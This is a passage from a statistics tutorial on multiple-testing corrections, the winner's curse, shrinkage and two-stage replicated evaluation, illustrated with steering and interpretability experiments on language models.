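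The correction is probably the main reason. With 48 units, the bootstrap is much less overconfident than with eight. When data are roughly normal, as they were in about half of the comparisons, the median is also a less precise summary than the one the Wilcoxon test uses. Other things being equal, intervals for the median should then detect fewer effects than the test. In the invented example with eight vectors, the bootstrap interval excludes zero but the Wilcoxon test is not significant. Neither method includes a correction there, so the disagreement comes entirely from the methods.

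Both of the pilot's methods treated the 48 differences as independent, although they came from six models tested on the same eight abstracts. A prompt that happens to suit one abstract may help all six models on that abstract. Resampling whole abstracts would account for this, but eight abstracts are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval.

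## Holm's correction and the choice of a family of tests

Suppose none of the 60 configurations in the invented screen has an effect. If the researcher tests each one at the 5% level, she will still get three significant results on average. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The tests in this screen are correlated because all 60 configurations share the same prompts and unsteered answers. The average is still three false positives, but they tend to occur together, so some screens would have none and others many more than three.

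### Family-wise error rate and false discovery rate

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when no results are significant.

Suppose 10 of the 60 configurations raise the rate of good answers by 15 points and the other 50 do nothing. The screen has about 25% power to detect an effect of that size. Without correction, it yields on average about 2.5 true positives and 2.5 false positives, which makes the false discovery rate roughly one half. If the tests were independent, the family-wise error rate would be 92%.

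The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to control the family-wise error rate, divides the significance level α by the number of tests *m*. With 60 tests and α = 0.05, a p-value must be at most 0.05/60, or about 0.00083, to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive is at most 60 × 0.05/60 = 5%, no matter how the tests depend on one another.

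### Holm's procedure

Holm's correction relaxes the threshold after each significant result:

1. Sort the *m* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*m*, the next with α/(*m* − 1), and so on, until the largest is compared with α itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That result and all those after it are not significant.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that this procedure controls the family-wise error rate for any combination of true and false null hypotheses. Suppose *t* of the *m* null hypotheses are true and the procedure rejects at least one of them. Let *j* be the step at which it first rejects a true one. The *j* − 1 hypotheses rejected earlier were all false, and only *m* − *t* are false, so *j* − 1 is at most *m* − *t*. Therefore *m* − *j* + 1, the number that divides α at step *j*,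 is at least *t*, and the p-value of the hypothesis rejected at that step is at most α/*t*. The probability that any of the *t* true hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most *t* × α/*t* = α, whether or not the tests are independent.

Hommel (1988) derives Holm's procedure from a general principle called closed testing, which rejects a hypothesis only if it also rejects every group of hypotheses containing it. Closed testing gives Holm's procedure when the test for each group of *k* hypotheses is Bonferroni's, with a threshold of α/*k*.

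Holm's correction gives every significant result that Bonferroni's does and sometimes more, under the same assumptions. The gain is small when few effects are real. In a family of 60 tests, the p-value threshold rises only from 0.00083 to 0.00098 after nine significant results.

### A worked example

Suppose the researcher tests five configurations and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.240.

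| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted | Bonferroni-adjusted | Benjamini-Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.033 |
| 0.030 | 0.0250 | 0.060 | 0.150 | 0.038 |
| 0.240 | 0.0500 | 0.240 | 1.000 | 0.240 |

Holm's procedure stops at 0.020, which is above 0.0167, so two results are significant. Bonferroni's correction leaves one.

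To adjust a p-value by Holm's method, she multiplies it by the number of hypotheses not yet rejected, here 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in turn. If the result is lower than the previous adjusted value, she uses that previous value instead. *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* explains that she can then compare each adjusted value directly with α and keep the family's error rate at or below α.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead. It finds the largest rank *i* at which the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i* × α/*m*, and the results with the *i* smallest p-values are significant. Here the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.030, is below 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, so four results are significant.

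This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. To cover every kind of dependence, she would have to divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, which is 2.3 for five tests and 4.7 for 60. With this smaller α, only the first of the five results is significant.

Holm's correction and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure differ most when many effects are real. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a family of 63 tests on a set of mathematics problems. Without correction, between 84% and 90% of the tests were significant, depending on the setting. Holm's correction reduced this to between 65% and 84%, while Benjamini-Hochberg left it unchanged. When 53 of 63 tests are significant, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold is 53/63 × 0.05, or 0.042, which is close to the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

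### Screening runs and final claims

Controlling the false discovery rate suits a screening run, where a false lead results only in an extra follow-up test. Holm's correction is better for a final claim that a particular configuration works, because a false discovery rate of 5% is an average over a list of results, and the weakest result on the list may be much less reliable than the rest.

Neither correction can make up for too little data. In the invented screen, a configuration with a true effect of 15 points has only about a 2% chance of a p-value below Holm's first threshold, 0.00083. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure uses the same threshold when only one p-value is small. The researcher would do better to rank the 60 configurations and test the most promising few on fresh prompts. If she picks five before seeing the new data, the new family has only five tests, and Holm's first threshold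 is 0.01. A later section describes this design.

### What permutation methods gain when tests are correlated

Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections allow for the worst possible dependence between tests. If all 60 configurations always gave identical results, there would be only one chance of a false positive, and a threshold of 0.05 would be low enough.

A permutation test can account for the actual correlations. The researcher uses the sign-flip test from an earlier section but flips the signs of all 60 differences on a prompt together. For each pattern of signs, she calculates the 60 average effects and keeps only the largest absolute value. The adjusted p-value for a configuration is the share of patterns in which this maximum is at least as large as the absolute value of the configuration's observed effect.

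If the estimates are normally distributed and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, this is equivalent to a threshold of about 0.0015 for a single p-value, compared with Bonferroni's 0.00083. With a correlation of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.009. Estimates for neighbouring layers and strengths may well be that strongly correlated, so the gain can be large. But the method needs the scores for every prompt, while anyone can apply Holm's correction to a published list of p-values.

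### Choosing the family

The choice of family often matters more than the choice of correction. Suppose the best of the 60 configurations has a p-value of 0.006. The adjusted p-value is 0.03 if the researcher corrects over the five strengths at its layer, and 0.36 if she corrects over all 60 configurations. Correcting separately at each of the 12 layers would give her 12 families, each with up to a 5% chance of a false positive. If she intends to report the best configuration from any layer, she has to correct over all 60.

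Nadaf defines a family as a set of tests from which one could have chosen a winner. Nadaf compared many interventions with the same misaligned model, and so corrected across all of those comparisons. The adjusted p-value was 0.0017 for removing the chosen directions during training and 0.53 for removing random ones. In another experiment, Nadaf did not correct the main comparison because it tested a single hypothesis fixed in advance. Correction would have reduced the test's power unnecessarily, since the comparison had not been selected from several.

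Other researchers group tests by the question they answer. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, studied whether irrelevant passages in a prompt affect a model's decisions. They sorted 158 tests into eight families of 2 to 72 tests and applied Holm's correction within each. As they point out, this controls the error rate within each family but not across all of them. If no effect were real, the chance of at least one false positive across the eight families could be as high as 40%.

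They also defined the families retrospectively, and at least one result seems to depend on that choice. They put open-weight models in a family of ten tests and closed-weight models in a family of six, because the two groups may differ in training and were tested through different interfaces. Passages about favourable outcomes made one closed-weight model, GPT-5.6 Sol, less cautious by 17 percentage points. Judging from the published confidence intervals, the Holm-adjusted p-value for this effect is roughly 0.02 in the family of six but would be about 0.08 in a combined family of 16. The reason for separating the models is sensible, but it would be more convincing if they had stated it before seeing the data. Most of their other effects are large enough to be significant either way.

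Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested whether models judge better when they give several weighted estimates instead of one. Before collecting the main data, Jhang published a list of tests for each of five model set-ups (the sixth had no tests), 45 tests in all, and applied Holm's correction within each list, treating it as a family. Eleven tests confirmed the predicted direction, and only one of those effects exceeded the minimum size Jhang had declared to be of interest. Because Jhang corrected the five families separately, the chance of at least one false positive across the study could still reach 25%, but nobody could regroup the tests afterwards to make a preferred result significant.

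Jung and colleagues tested steering at six strengths in two directions. They corrected over the two directions at each strength but not across strengths. The main results at the two highest strengths would remain significant in a family of all 12 tests, because their adjusted p-values were below 0.001 and would still be below about 0.012. The results of the pilot, which used 30 stories per condition, are less secure. The pilot found significant effects in both directions at the two highest strengths and in one direction at strength 4. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that correcting over all 12 tests would have made the result at strength 4 and one of the two at strength 16 non-significant.

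For example, the interpretability study *Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) put its 21 original comparisons in four Holm families and used separate testing procedures for later analyses. Readers can judge such divisions only if the paper lists every test in each family, as *More Than Just Style* (2026) does in its study of how personality affects language models.

Van der Weijden and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple comparisons across the animals, actors and politicians whose popularity they tried to transmit from one model to another. They argue that each one is a replication of the same experiment rather than a separate hypothesis, because their claim is that transmission occurs broadly. They also warn against treating the interval for any single animal as a significant result.

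The natural way to test a broad claim about the effect across animals is with a single test, for instance of the average effect, which needs no correction. Claims about individual animals do need one. In one model, fine-tuning on data from a teacher model that favored elephants, dogs or tigers made the student model less likely to name that animal. Anyone claiming that the reversal is real for elephants should correct for the number of animals tested, because elephants were picked from a longer list.

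A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction either. Cacioli's preregistered criterion required significant results for all nine combinations of model size and training length. If the effect is absent in even one combination, the chance of meeting the criterion is at most 5%, because that combination's test would have to give a false positive.

### Arguments for and against correcting

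The main objection to correction is the loss of power. With ten generations per prompt, the researcher needed 283 prompts for a single test to have 80% power to detect a 5-point effect. For the same power, she needs about 420 prompts with Bonferroni's threshold for five tests and about 630 with the threshold for 60. These increases matter, but going from five tests to 60 raises the number of prompts by only half.

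Critics also object that correction makes the evidence for one configuration depend on what else the researcher tried. The same 40 answers can give a significant result in a study of one layer but not in a study of 12. Penalising the more thorough study seems unfair, and it gives researchers a reason to split their work into small papers or small families of tests.

The data for a configuration chosen in advance are equally strong evidence in both studies. The difference arises when the researcher uses the results to decide which configuration to report. The best of 60 useless configurations will usually look good, so the winner's result is weak evidence unless the threshold accounts for the search. Neuroscientists made this point with a brain scan of a dead salmon, which a later section describes. The search also includes attempts that never reach the paper. If the researcher tried three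 grading prompts on each of 60 configurations and kept the most favourable results, she ran 180 tests.

In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, seven of the 16 tests in the main family were significant without correction, and six were significant with Holm's correction. The one that lost significance was a negative control, a case included because it should show no effect.

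The same paper points out that its experiment ran each question once, with the model always choosing its most probable token. Its p-values therefore account for variation between questions but not for the randomness of the model's answers. No correction for multiple comparisons solves this problem.

On balance, a correction should cover every test whose result the researcher would have announced as a success if it had been the only significant one. She should choose this family of tests before seeing the data and publish all the unadjusted p-values, so that readers who would have chosen a different family can apply Holm's procedure to it themselves.

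### The resolution of resampled p-values

As with the sign-flip test, a p-value from *B* random draws cannot be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1). With 60 tests, the smallest p-value must be at most 1/1,200 to pass Holm's correction, so the researcher needs at least 1,199 draws.

She should use many more than 1,199 draws. With exactly that number, a result passes only if no draw is as extreme as the observed effect. If the true p-value is 0.0004, less than half the threshold, that happens only 62% of the time. With 10,000 draws the same result passes about 95% of the time, and with 100,000 it almost always does. The extra draws take little compute, since they only rearrange existing scores. They don't remove the lower limit of 2/2ⁿ that having only *n* pairs places on the p-value.

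Correction also multiplies the smallest p-value that resampling can produce. Jung and colleagues compared predictions from a model's activations with predictions from the text alone, in a family of 120 tests with 10,000 resamples each. All eight comparisons for the next event in a story had an adjusted p-value of 0.012, the smallest possible (120/10,001). The true values may be far smaller, so 0.012 is best read as an upper limit. For some of their other families, they set the number of resamples for each test to 100 times the number of tests in the family, or to 10,000 if that was larger. This keeps the smallest possible adjusted value below 0.01, however large the family is.

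### Simultaneous confidence intervals

Many papers adjust their p-values but not their confidence intervals. *More Than Just Style* reports ordinary 95% intervals, labelled "marginal", beside raw and adjusted p-values. Jung et al. and Zheng et al. call their intervals "pointwise". Both words mean that each interval has a 95% chance of containing its own true value, with no correction for the other intervals.

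In the worked example, suppose the configuration with p = 0.030 has an estimated effect of 6.5 points and a standard error of 3. Its ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 12.4 points and excludes zero, but its Holm-adjusted p-value is 0.060. A reader who saw only the interval would conclude that the effect is significant.

Simultaneous intervals solve this problem by applying the 95% confidence level to the whole set. The simplest version gives each of *m* intervals a confidence level of 1 − 0.05/*m*. The chance that any of them misses is then at most 5%, by the same addition of probabilities as in Bonferroni's correction. With five tests, each interval has a level of 99%, and the one above widens to between −1.2 and 14.2 points. With 60 tests, the margin rises from 1.96 to 3.34 standard errors. In the invented screen, that would widen the margin on each estimate from 23 points either way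 to about 39.

The researcher can narrow the intervals if the estimates are correlated. In each bootstrap resample, she divides every estimate's deviation from its original value by its standard error and records the largest of the 60 results. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 3.34. For normal estimates with a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 2.6.

Bonferroni intervals can disagree with Holm's test. For the 17-point effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Zheng and colleagues give a pointwise interval from 0.6 to 33.1. A Bonferroni interval for the family of six would run from about −5 to 39 and include zero. Holm's test should still find the effect significant, because the evidence for the other five is stronger, so this effect is tested last, at a threshold of 0.05. Their tests were also one-sided, which makes disagreement with the interval more likely. Researchers can reasonably report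 both results if they state which correction each one uses.

Simultaneous intervals also remain valid if the researcher looks at all 60 and reports only the most impressive one. If every interval contains its true value, so does the one she picks. The estimate at its centre will still tend to be too high, for reasons given in the next section.

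## How selection and low power inflate effects

Holm's correction limits false positives but doesn't change the estimated effects, which are often too large. A researcher who reports the largest of many estimates has usually picked one inflated by luck. A researcher who tests a single configuration and reports the result only if it is significant also tends to overstate the effect, because in a small study an estimate often has to exceed the true effect to reach significance. Statisticians call both problems the winner's curse.

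### Choosing the largest estimate

Suppose that none of the 60 configurations in the invented screen has any effect and that we know the unsteered rate is exactly 50%. With 40 prompts, each configuration's rate of good answers has a standard error of 7.9 points. The largest of 60 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.3, so the best configuration will appear to beat the baseline by about 2.3 standard errors, or 18 points, on average. Each of the 60 estimates is correct on average, and the bias comes entirely from picking the highest one after seeing them all.

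The configurations share the same prompts, which reduces the bias somewhat because an unusually easy set of prompts raises all 60 scores rather than just one. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best useless configuration leads by about 13 points instead of 18.

The bias from selecting the best result grows slowly with the number of candidates. Compared with screening 60 configurations on 40 prompts, choosing the best of 131,000 autoencoder features with no effect on the same number of prompts would only about double the bias, to 35 points. Screening five configurations instead of 60 would halve the original bias, and so would using 160 prompts instead of 40.

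Correcting the p-value leaves the effect estimate inflated. If the winner gives 28 good answers out of 40, its estimated effect is 20 points and its exact p-value is 0.017. Multiplying by 60 gives an adjusted p-value of about 1, which summarizes the evidence fairly, but the estimate is still 20 points. For configurations that pass the correction, the stricter threshold makes the overstatement worse. With 60 tests, a configuration with a true effect of 15 points can pass Holm's first threshold only if its estimate is at least 26 points.

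### Reporting only significant results

Now suppose the researcher tests one configuration, fixed in advance, with a true effect of 5 points. She compares 40 steered answers with 40 unsteered ones as separate samples, which gives a standard error of 11.2 points. Only estimates beyond about 22 points in either direction are significant, so every significant estimate is at least 4.4 times the size of the true effect. Her power is about 7%, and about one significant result in nine has the wrong sign, which would make the vector look harmful.

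Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, recommend that researchers estimate the type S (sign) error rate and the type M (magnitude) error for their own study designs. The type S error rate is the probability that a significant estimate has the wrong sign. The type M error, or exaggeration ratio, is the average absolute size of significant estimates divided by the absolute size of the true effect. For normally distributed estimates, both depend only on the true effect divided by the standard error of the estimate. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) explains this for the exaggeration ratio.

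| Power | True effect, in standard errors | Average exaggeration of significant results | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.8 | 1.1 times | Almost none |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.4 times | Almost none |
| 25% | 1.3 | 2.0 times | 0.2% |
| 10% | 0.65 | 3.7 times | 5% |
| 7% | 0.45 | 5.3 times | 11% |

The invented screen has about 25% power for a 15-point effect, so significant estimates of such an effect will average about 30 points. Van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, also prove that, among significant results, the usual confidence interval contains the true value less often than it should whenever power is below 50%. For the configuration with a true effect of 5 points, a 95% interval contains the true value in only about 55% of significant results.

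Gelman and Carlin's main example is a survey of 2,972 people, in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. This 8-point difference had a p-value of 0.015, but research on sex ratios suggested that the true difference was well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and overstate the difference eightfold on average.

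*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* measures how much small studies exaggerate effects by drawing small samples from a large set of recordings of brain activity. With 30 people, power averaged about 10%, and 98.6% of the significant features had effect sizes more than five times those in the full dataset. Effect size there is a share of variance, which for small effects grows with the square of the difference between groups, so a fivefold exaggeration means that the difference was about 2.2 times too large. In comparisons of language classifiers, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) finds that significant results are more likely to exaggerate the effect or get its sign wrong when the test set is smaller, the true difference is smaller or the two models disagree more. Both errors are therefore especially likely when an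 intervention changes many answers in both directions for a small net gain.

These calculations need a value for the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin insist on taking it from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. Published estimates may be inflated too, so the researcher should try several plausible values. Gelman (2016), in *more on my paper with john carlin*, says he wouldn't typically use the tools himself, because he doesn't want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, was surprised by this, since the original article recommends the calculations both before and after data collection. The calculations still apply wherever researchers do filter results by significance. They are most useful before a study, to show that a design with 7% power can't produce a significant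 estimate close to the true effect.

### Regression to the mean

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for how much a candidate's score overstates its performance when someone picks it as the best of several. They study systems in which a language model proposes changes to its own instructions, scores them on a small set of tasks and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Choosing a steering configuration from a sweep is the same kind of decision.

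Let *τ* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true effects, and *e* the standard deviation of the noise that differs from one candidate to another. The measured effects then have a standard deviation of *σ* = √(*τ*² + *e*²), and *h*² = *τ*²/*σ*² is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. With *κ* as the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates:

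average overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *σ* × *κ* + average shared error

The best candidate's measured lead over the average candidate is *σκ* on average. A share *h*² of that lead is real, and the rest is luck. On new prompts only the real part remains, so the winner's score falls back towards the average (regression to the mean). The shared error, such as noise in the common baseline, affects all candidates equally and averages zero if no earlier choice used the same prompts.

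For the 60 invented configurations, *κ* is 2.3:

| Spread of true effects (*τ*) | Prompts | *h*² | Measured lead of the winner | True lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40 | 0 | 18 points | 0 points | 18 points |
| 5 points | 40 | 0.29 | 22 points | 6 points | 16 points |
| 5 points | 400 | 0.80 | 13 points | 10 points | 3 points |

With more prompts, the winner looks less impressive but is really better, because the screen picks out good configurations more reliably.

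The formula describes the best candidate before anyone decides whether to accept it, and accepting only apparent improvements adds a second bias. Hu and Tang give the example of a single change that does one standard error of harm. When it happens to look beneficial, its measured effect is on average 1.53 standard errors too high, so it seems to help by about half a standard error.

### Shrinkage

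Shrinkage uses the same reasoning to correct an estimate, by keeping only the share of the lead that is likely to be real:

shrunken effect = average effect of all candidates + *h*² × (measured effect − average effect)

Suppose the 60 configurations have an average effect of 2 points and the largest measured effect is 24. With *h*² = 0.29, the shrunken estimate for that configuration is 2 + 0.29 × 22, or about 8 points. Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking because all the configurations have the same amount of noise.

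To estimate *h*², the researcher subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the 60 measured effects. If the measured effects have a variance of 87.5 and the noise accounts for 62.5 (7.9²), *τ*² is 25. Even with 60 independent configurations, this estimate is rough, and values of *h*² from about 0.1 to 0.4 would be plausible. Correlated errors also change the calculation, so Hu and Tang estimate the relevant noise from the differences between candidates on each item.

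The formula assumes that true effects are normally distributed, which is a more serious problem for steering. In Hu and Tang's data, a few disastrous rewrites increased the spread of true effects, which made the leading candidates' scores seem more reliable than they were. Steering at very high strengths can ruin the text in the same way, and a researcher who includes those configurations when estimating *τ* will shrink the winner too little.

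*Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) likewise warns that shrinkage based on a distribution that fits the true effects poorly can leave most of the bias or even increase it. In the simulations of *Valuing Winners* (2026), the bias was largest when samples were small, noise was high and the candidates were nearly tied. Under those conditions, some resampling methods overcorrected and made the winner look worse than it was. When one candidate was clearly better, the uncorrected estimate was often the most accurate. A shrunken estimate is a good guide to the likely result of a follow-up study, but it can't replace running the study.

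### Measured overstatement in self-improvement loops

To check the formula, Hu and Tang scored every proposed instruction on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, only 1% to 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the setting. Shrinking the winners' leads brought their average within 0.6 points of the held-out average, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage.

They also applied the formula, adjusted for accepting only apparent improvements, to loops that ran on small selection sets. For changes accepted in the first round with 16 items, it predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. Errors in individual settings were sometimes large, including one where the prediction was 7.0 points and the observed value was 12.9. In later rounds, the loops reused the same items, so the formula no longer applied. A single sweep over layers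 and strengths resembles the first round, but then adjusting the strength, the prompt format and the judge on the same 40 prompts resembles the later rounds.

A preregistered study tested the loops on four combinations of model and task, with eight seeds for each. With 16 selection items, the loops' final scores on those items exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The larger set also led to better instructions on TREC, a question-sorting task, but not on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Stricter rules for accepting changes did not improve the final results.

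Hu and Tang found the same problem with a newer model that started from an already competent instruction, and with GEPA, a widely used program for optimising prompts. The table shows average gains in percentage points with 16 selection items. The Banking77 task is to sort bank customers' questions.

| System | Task | Gain on the selection items | Gain on held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
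| GEPA | Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GEPA | GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Loop from a competent instruction | TREC | 12.5 | −2.2 |
| Loop from a competent instruction | Banking77 | 14.1 | 0.0 |

All these systems change instructions rather than activations, so the sizes may differ for steering. But the selection step is the same, and a set of 40 prompts is closer to 16 than to 256.

### Where selection enters interpretability work

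Researchers often choose which layer to steer by looking for the largest effect. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They steered one layer at a time while the model read a transcript without the behaviour, then asked the model whether the behaviour was present. They measured the shift towards "yes", scaled so that 1 equals the normal gap between transcripts with and without the behaviour. They then chose the five neighbouring layers with the largest total shift, which were layers 11 to 15 for deception and 6 to 10 for the other two behaviours. According to Bajwa and Poesio, the original work on contrastive activation addition also picked the layer with the largest effect.

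The shift from that search would have been biased upward if they had reported it as their result, but they chose the layers on training transcripts and measured the effect on others. For deception, steering at twice the standard strength gave a shift of 1.53 on held-out facts from the same dataset, 0.35 on role-playing scenarios and 0.05 on a third set of prompts. The effect was smaller for other kinds of prompts, and the winner's curse doesn't explain this drop, because none of the three test sets influenced the choice of layers.

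The choice of layers can also bias a comparison between methods. Bajwa and Poesio used one type of steering vector to choose the layers, then used those layers for all three types they compared. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the type used to choose them. In a fair comparison, every method, including the baseline, has the same opportunity to be tuned.

Choosing the best strength or feature inflates effects in the same way as choosing the best layer, but the choice of prompts can create an apparent effect even when the researcher tests only one configuration. Suppose the unsteered model has a 50% chance of answering each of the 40 invented prompts well. The researcher runs it once, keeps the 20 prompts with bad answers and steers the model on those. A useless vector will give about 10 good answers, an apparent improvement from 0% to 50%. To avoid this, she needs to compare the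 steered answers with new unsteered answers to the same 20 prompts.

Researchers can also inflate an effect by choosing the metric or the judge after seeing the results. Bajwa and Poesio also had another language model rate the steered model's own answers for sycophancy from 1 to 10. With one vector at standard strength, the average rating rose from about 1 to above 9, while the model's yes-or-no answers shifted away from sycophancy. Coherence ratings fell sharply at the same strength. Bajwa and Poesio report both measures of sycophancy, but a researcher who picked one afterwards could have claimed either a large increase or a decrease. In the study of harmful proposals described earlier, choosing the most favourable judge instead of the least favourable one would have more than tripled the estimated effect.

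### When a held-out test set removes the bias

If the researcher fixes one configuration and tests it on prompts that had no influence on her choices, the luck that helped it get selected no longer affects its score. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) explain in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* that this works when people choose from a finite list of treatments, give everyone the same treatment and average the outcomes they observe. A steering configuration applied to every prompt fits that description if the scores are accurate.

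Separate data do not help if the scores have a systematic error that the search can exploit. Bastani and colleagues simulated assigning refugees to cities when no assignment could produce higher employment than a random one. Estimating the outcomes with a predictive model still showed gains of about 60%. They also prove that training a second model on separate data for the evaluation does not rule out such false gains, because both models can make the same errors.

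Errors by an automated judge can also inflate effects. If the judge scores blunt answers as honest, a search over 60 configurations will favour the ones that make the model blunt. Testing the chosen configurations on held-out prompts with the same judge removes the inflation due to chance but not the inflation due to this error, so the researcher also needs human grades or a judge that wasn't used in the search.

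A held-out set also loses its value if she keeps adjusting the configuration in response to its results, or if it contains reworded versions of the screening prompts. If she publishes the held-out result only when it is significant, the type M error returns. The set must also be large enough to estimate the effect precisely. In Hu and Tang's loops, testing the first and the latest instruction on 64 unused items removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred items. The next section explains how to plan such a test.

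### Strong and weak p-values in psychology

Psychology has much more evidence than interpretability on how well selected results replicate. In *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan cites a replication rate of 74% for findings with an original p-value of at most 0.005, and 28% for those between 0.005 and 0.05. For whole papers, he gives a rate of 62% if fewer than a third of their significant p-values were above 0.01, and 33% if more than a third were.

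The 74% and 28% come from *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 103 findings from four large replication projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Overall, 49% replicated, which generally meant that the replication found a significant effect in the same direction. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers and succeeded for about half of the papers. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The project attributes some of this fall to regression to the mean, because it selected only positive results, but differences between the original studies and the replications may also have contributed.

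The general pattern should carry over to interpretability, because a weak p-value is always easier to get by chance than a strong one. The percentages should differ, since they depend on what share of the tested effects are real and how much power the studies have. If 10% of tested configurations work and power is 25%, about 59% of results with p-values up to 0.005 are real, compared with 32% of those between 0.005 and 0.05. If half the configurations work and power is 80%, the figures are 99% and 87%.

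Bogdan also uses the share of significant p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 as a warning sign. With 80% power, only 26% should fall in that range. But freerangestats.info's *Power and 'fragile' p-values* (2025) points out that the expected share depends on power. It is about 46% at 50% power and 76% at the 7% power of the invented example, so a cluster of p-values in this range may come from small studies rather than selective reporting.

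Small p-values may be less reassuring in interpretability than in psychology. A psychologist usually needs many participants to get a p-value below 0.005, while an interpretability researcher can get one by generating thousands of answers with one vector on one model, or by treating related answers as independent. Such a result may not hold for a refitted vector. But new data are much easier to collect in interpretability. If a steering vector's effect has p = 0.02, testing it on several hundred new prompts may take only a few hours of computing, so there is little reason not to run the test.

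## From a screening run to a replicated evaluation

Retesting a promising configuration on new prompts works best as the second stage of a planned study. The first stage is a screening run, which tests many configurations using little compute. The second is a replicated evaluation of the few that looked best.

### The procedure

1. Screen all the configurations, for instance with one generation per prompt.
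2. Promote some of them to the second stage by a rule written before the screen, such as "the three with the highest rate of good answers".
3. Freeze the plan for the second stage: the configurations, the metric, the judge and its grading prompt, the number of prompts and generations, the family of tests and the smallest effect of interest.
4. Run the promoted configurations and the unsteered model on fresh prompts with new seeds. For a claim about a method of fitting vectors, refit the vectors too.
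5. Report effects, intervals and p-values from the second stage alone, and describe the screen only as the way of choosing candidates.

A poor rule in step 2 wastes effort but doesn't bias the second stage, because the new prompts weren't used to choose the configurations. Writing the rule down also fixes how many configurations go forward, and so how many tests Holm's correction has to cover. The second stage needs new estimates because the best of 60 useless configurations can easily appear to help by 18 points in the screen.

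The smallest effect of interest is the smallest change that would matter in practice, for example 5 percentage points fewer sycophantic answers. The researcher uses it to choose the sample size and, after the evaluation, to distinguish an effect too small to matter from an estimate too imprecise to interpret.

### Preregistration

A preregistration is a dated plan that researchers deposit before collecting the data it covers, in a place where they can't change it unnoticed. They can also publish a cryptographic hash of the plan and the code, a short string computed from the files. If anyone edits the files, computing the hash again gives a different string.

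Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, followed this approach with a probe, a small model trained to read information from a language model's activations. The language model, Gemma-4-31B, chose between two paths in a puzzle, and the probe had to identify a state on the path that Gemma did not choose. Sion compared about 2,000 fitted versions of the probe on 4,800 puzzles, froze the selected ones and evaluated them once on 4,800 new puzzles.

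The plan stated that the result would be "insufficient" if fewer than 180 pairs of puzzles were usable or fewer than 100 puzzle families contributed. Otherwise, the probe had to beat four baselines, each by a margin whose 95% interval lay above zero. It got both puzzles right in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. The test met the plan's minimums, so the failure could not be blamed on too little data. The probe had already trailed this baseline on the development data, by 3.0% to 15.6%, but Sion kept the criterion and reported that the probe had not met it.

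Preregistration doesn't prevent every decision that depends on data. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, preregistered four studies of harnesses (the prompts, token limits and answer-reading rules around a fixed language model). They disclose that pilot data had shown the likely direction of two of their first four hypotheses, and that they changed the main tests for one of them twice before freezing the plan. In the fourth study, they failed to record some of the required hashes before the first replication run, so they present all its results as descriptive.

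### Why pooling the stages misleads

Combining the screening answers with the new ones biases the estimate upward, even though more data usually improve an estimate. The researcher promoted the configuration because its screening answers looked good, and the pooled average still includes the luck in those answers.

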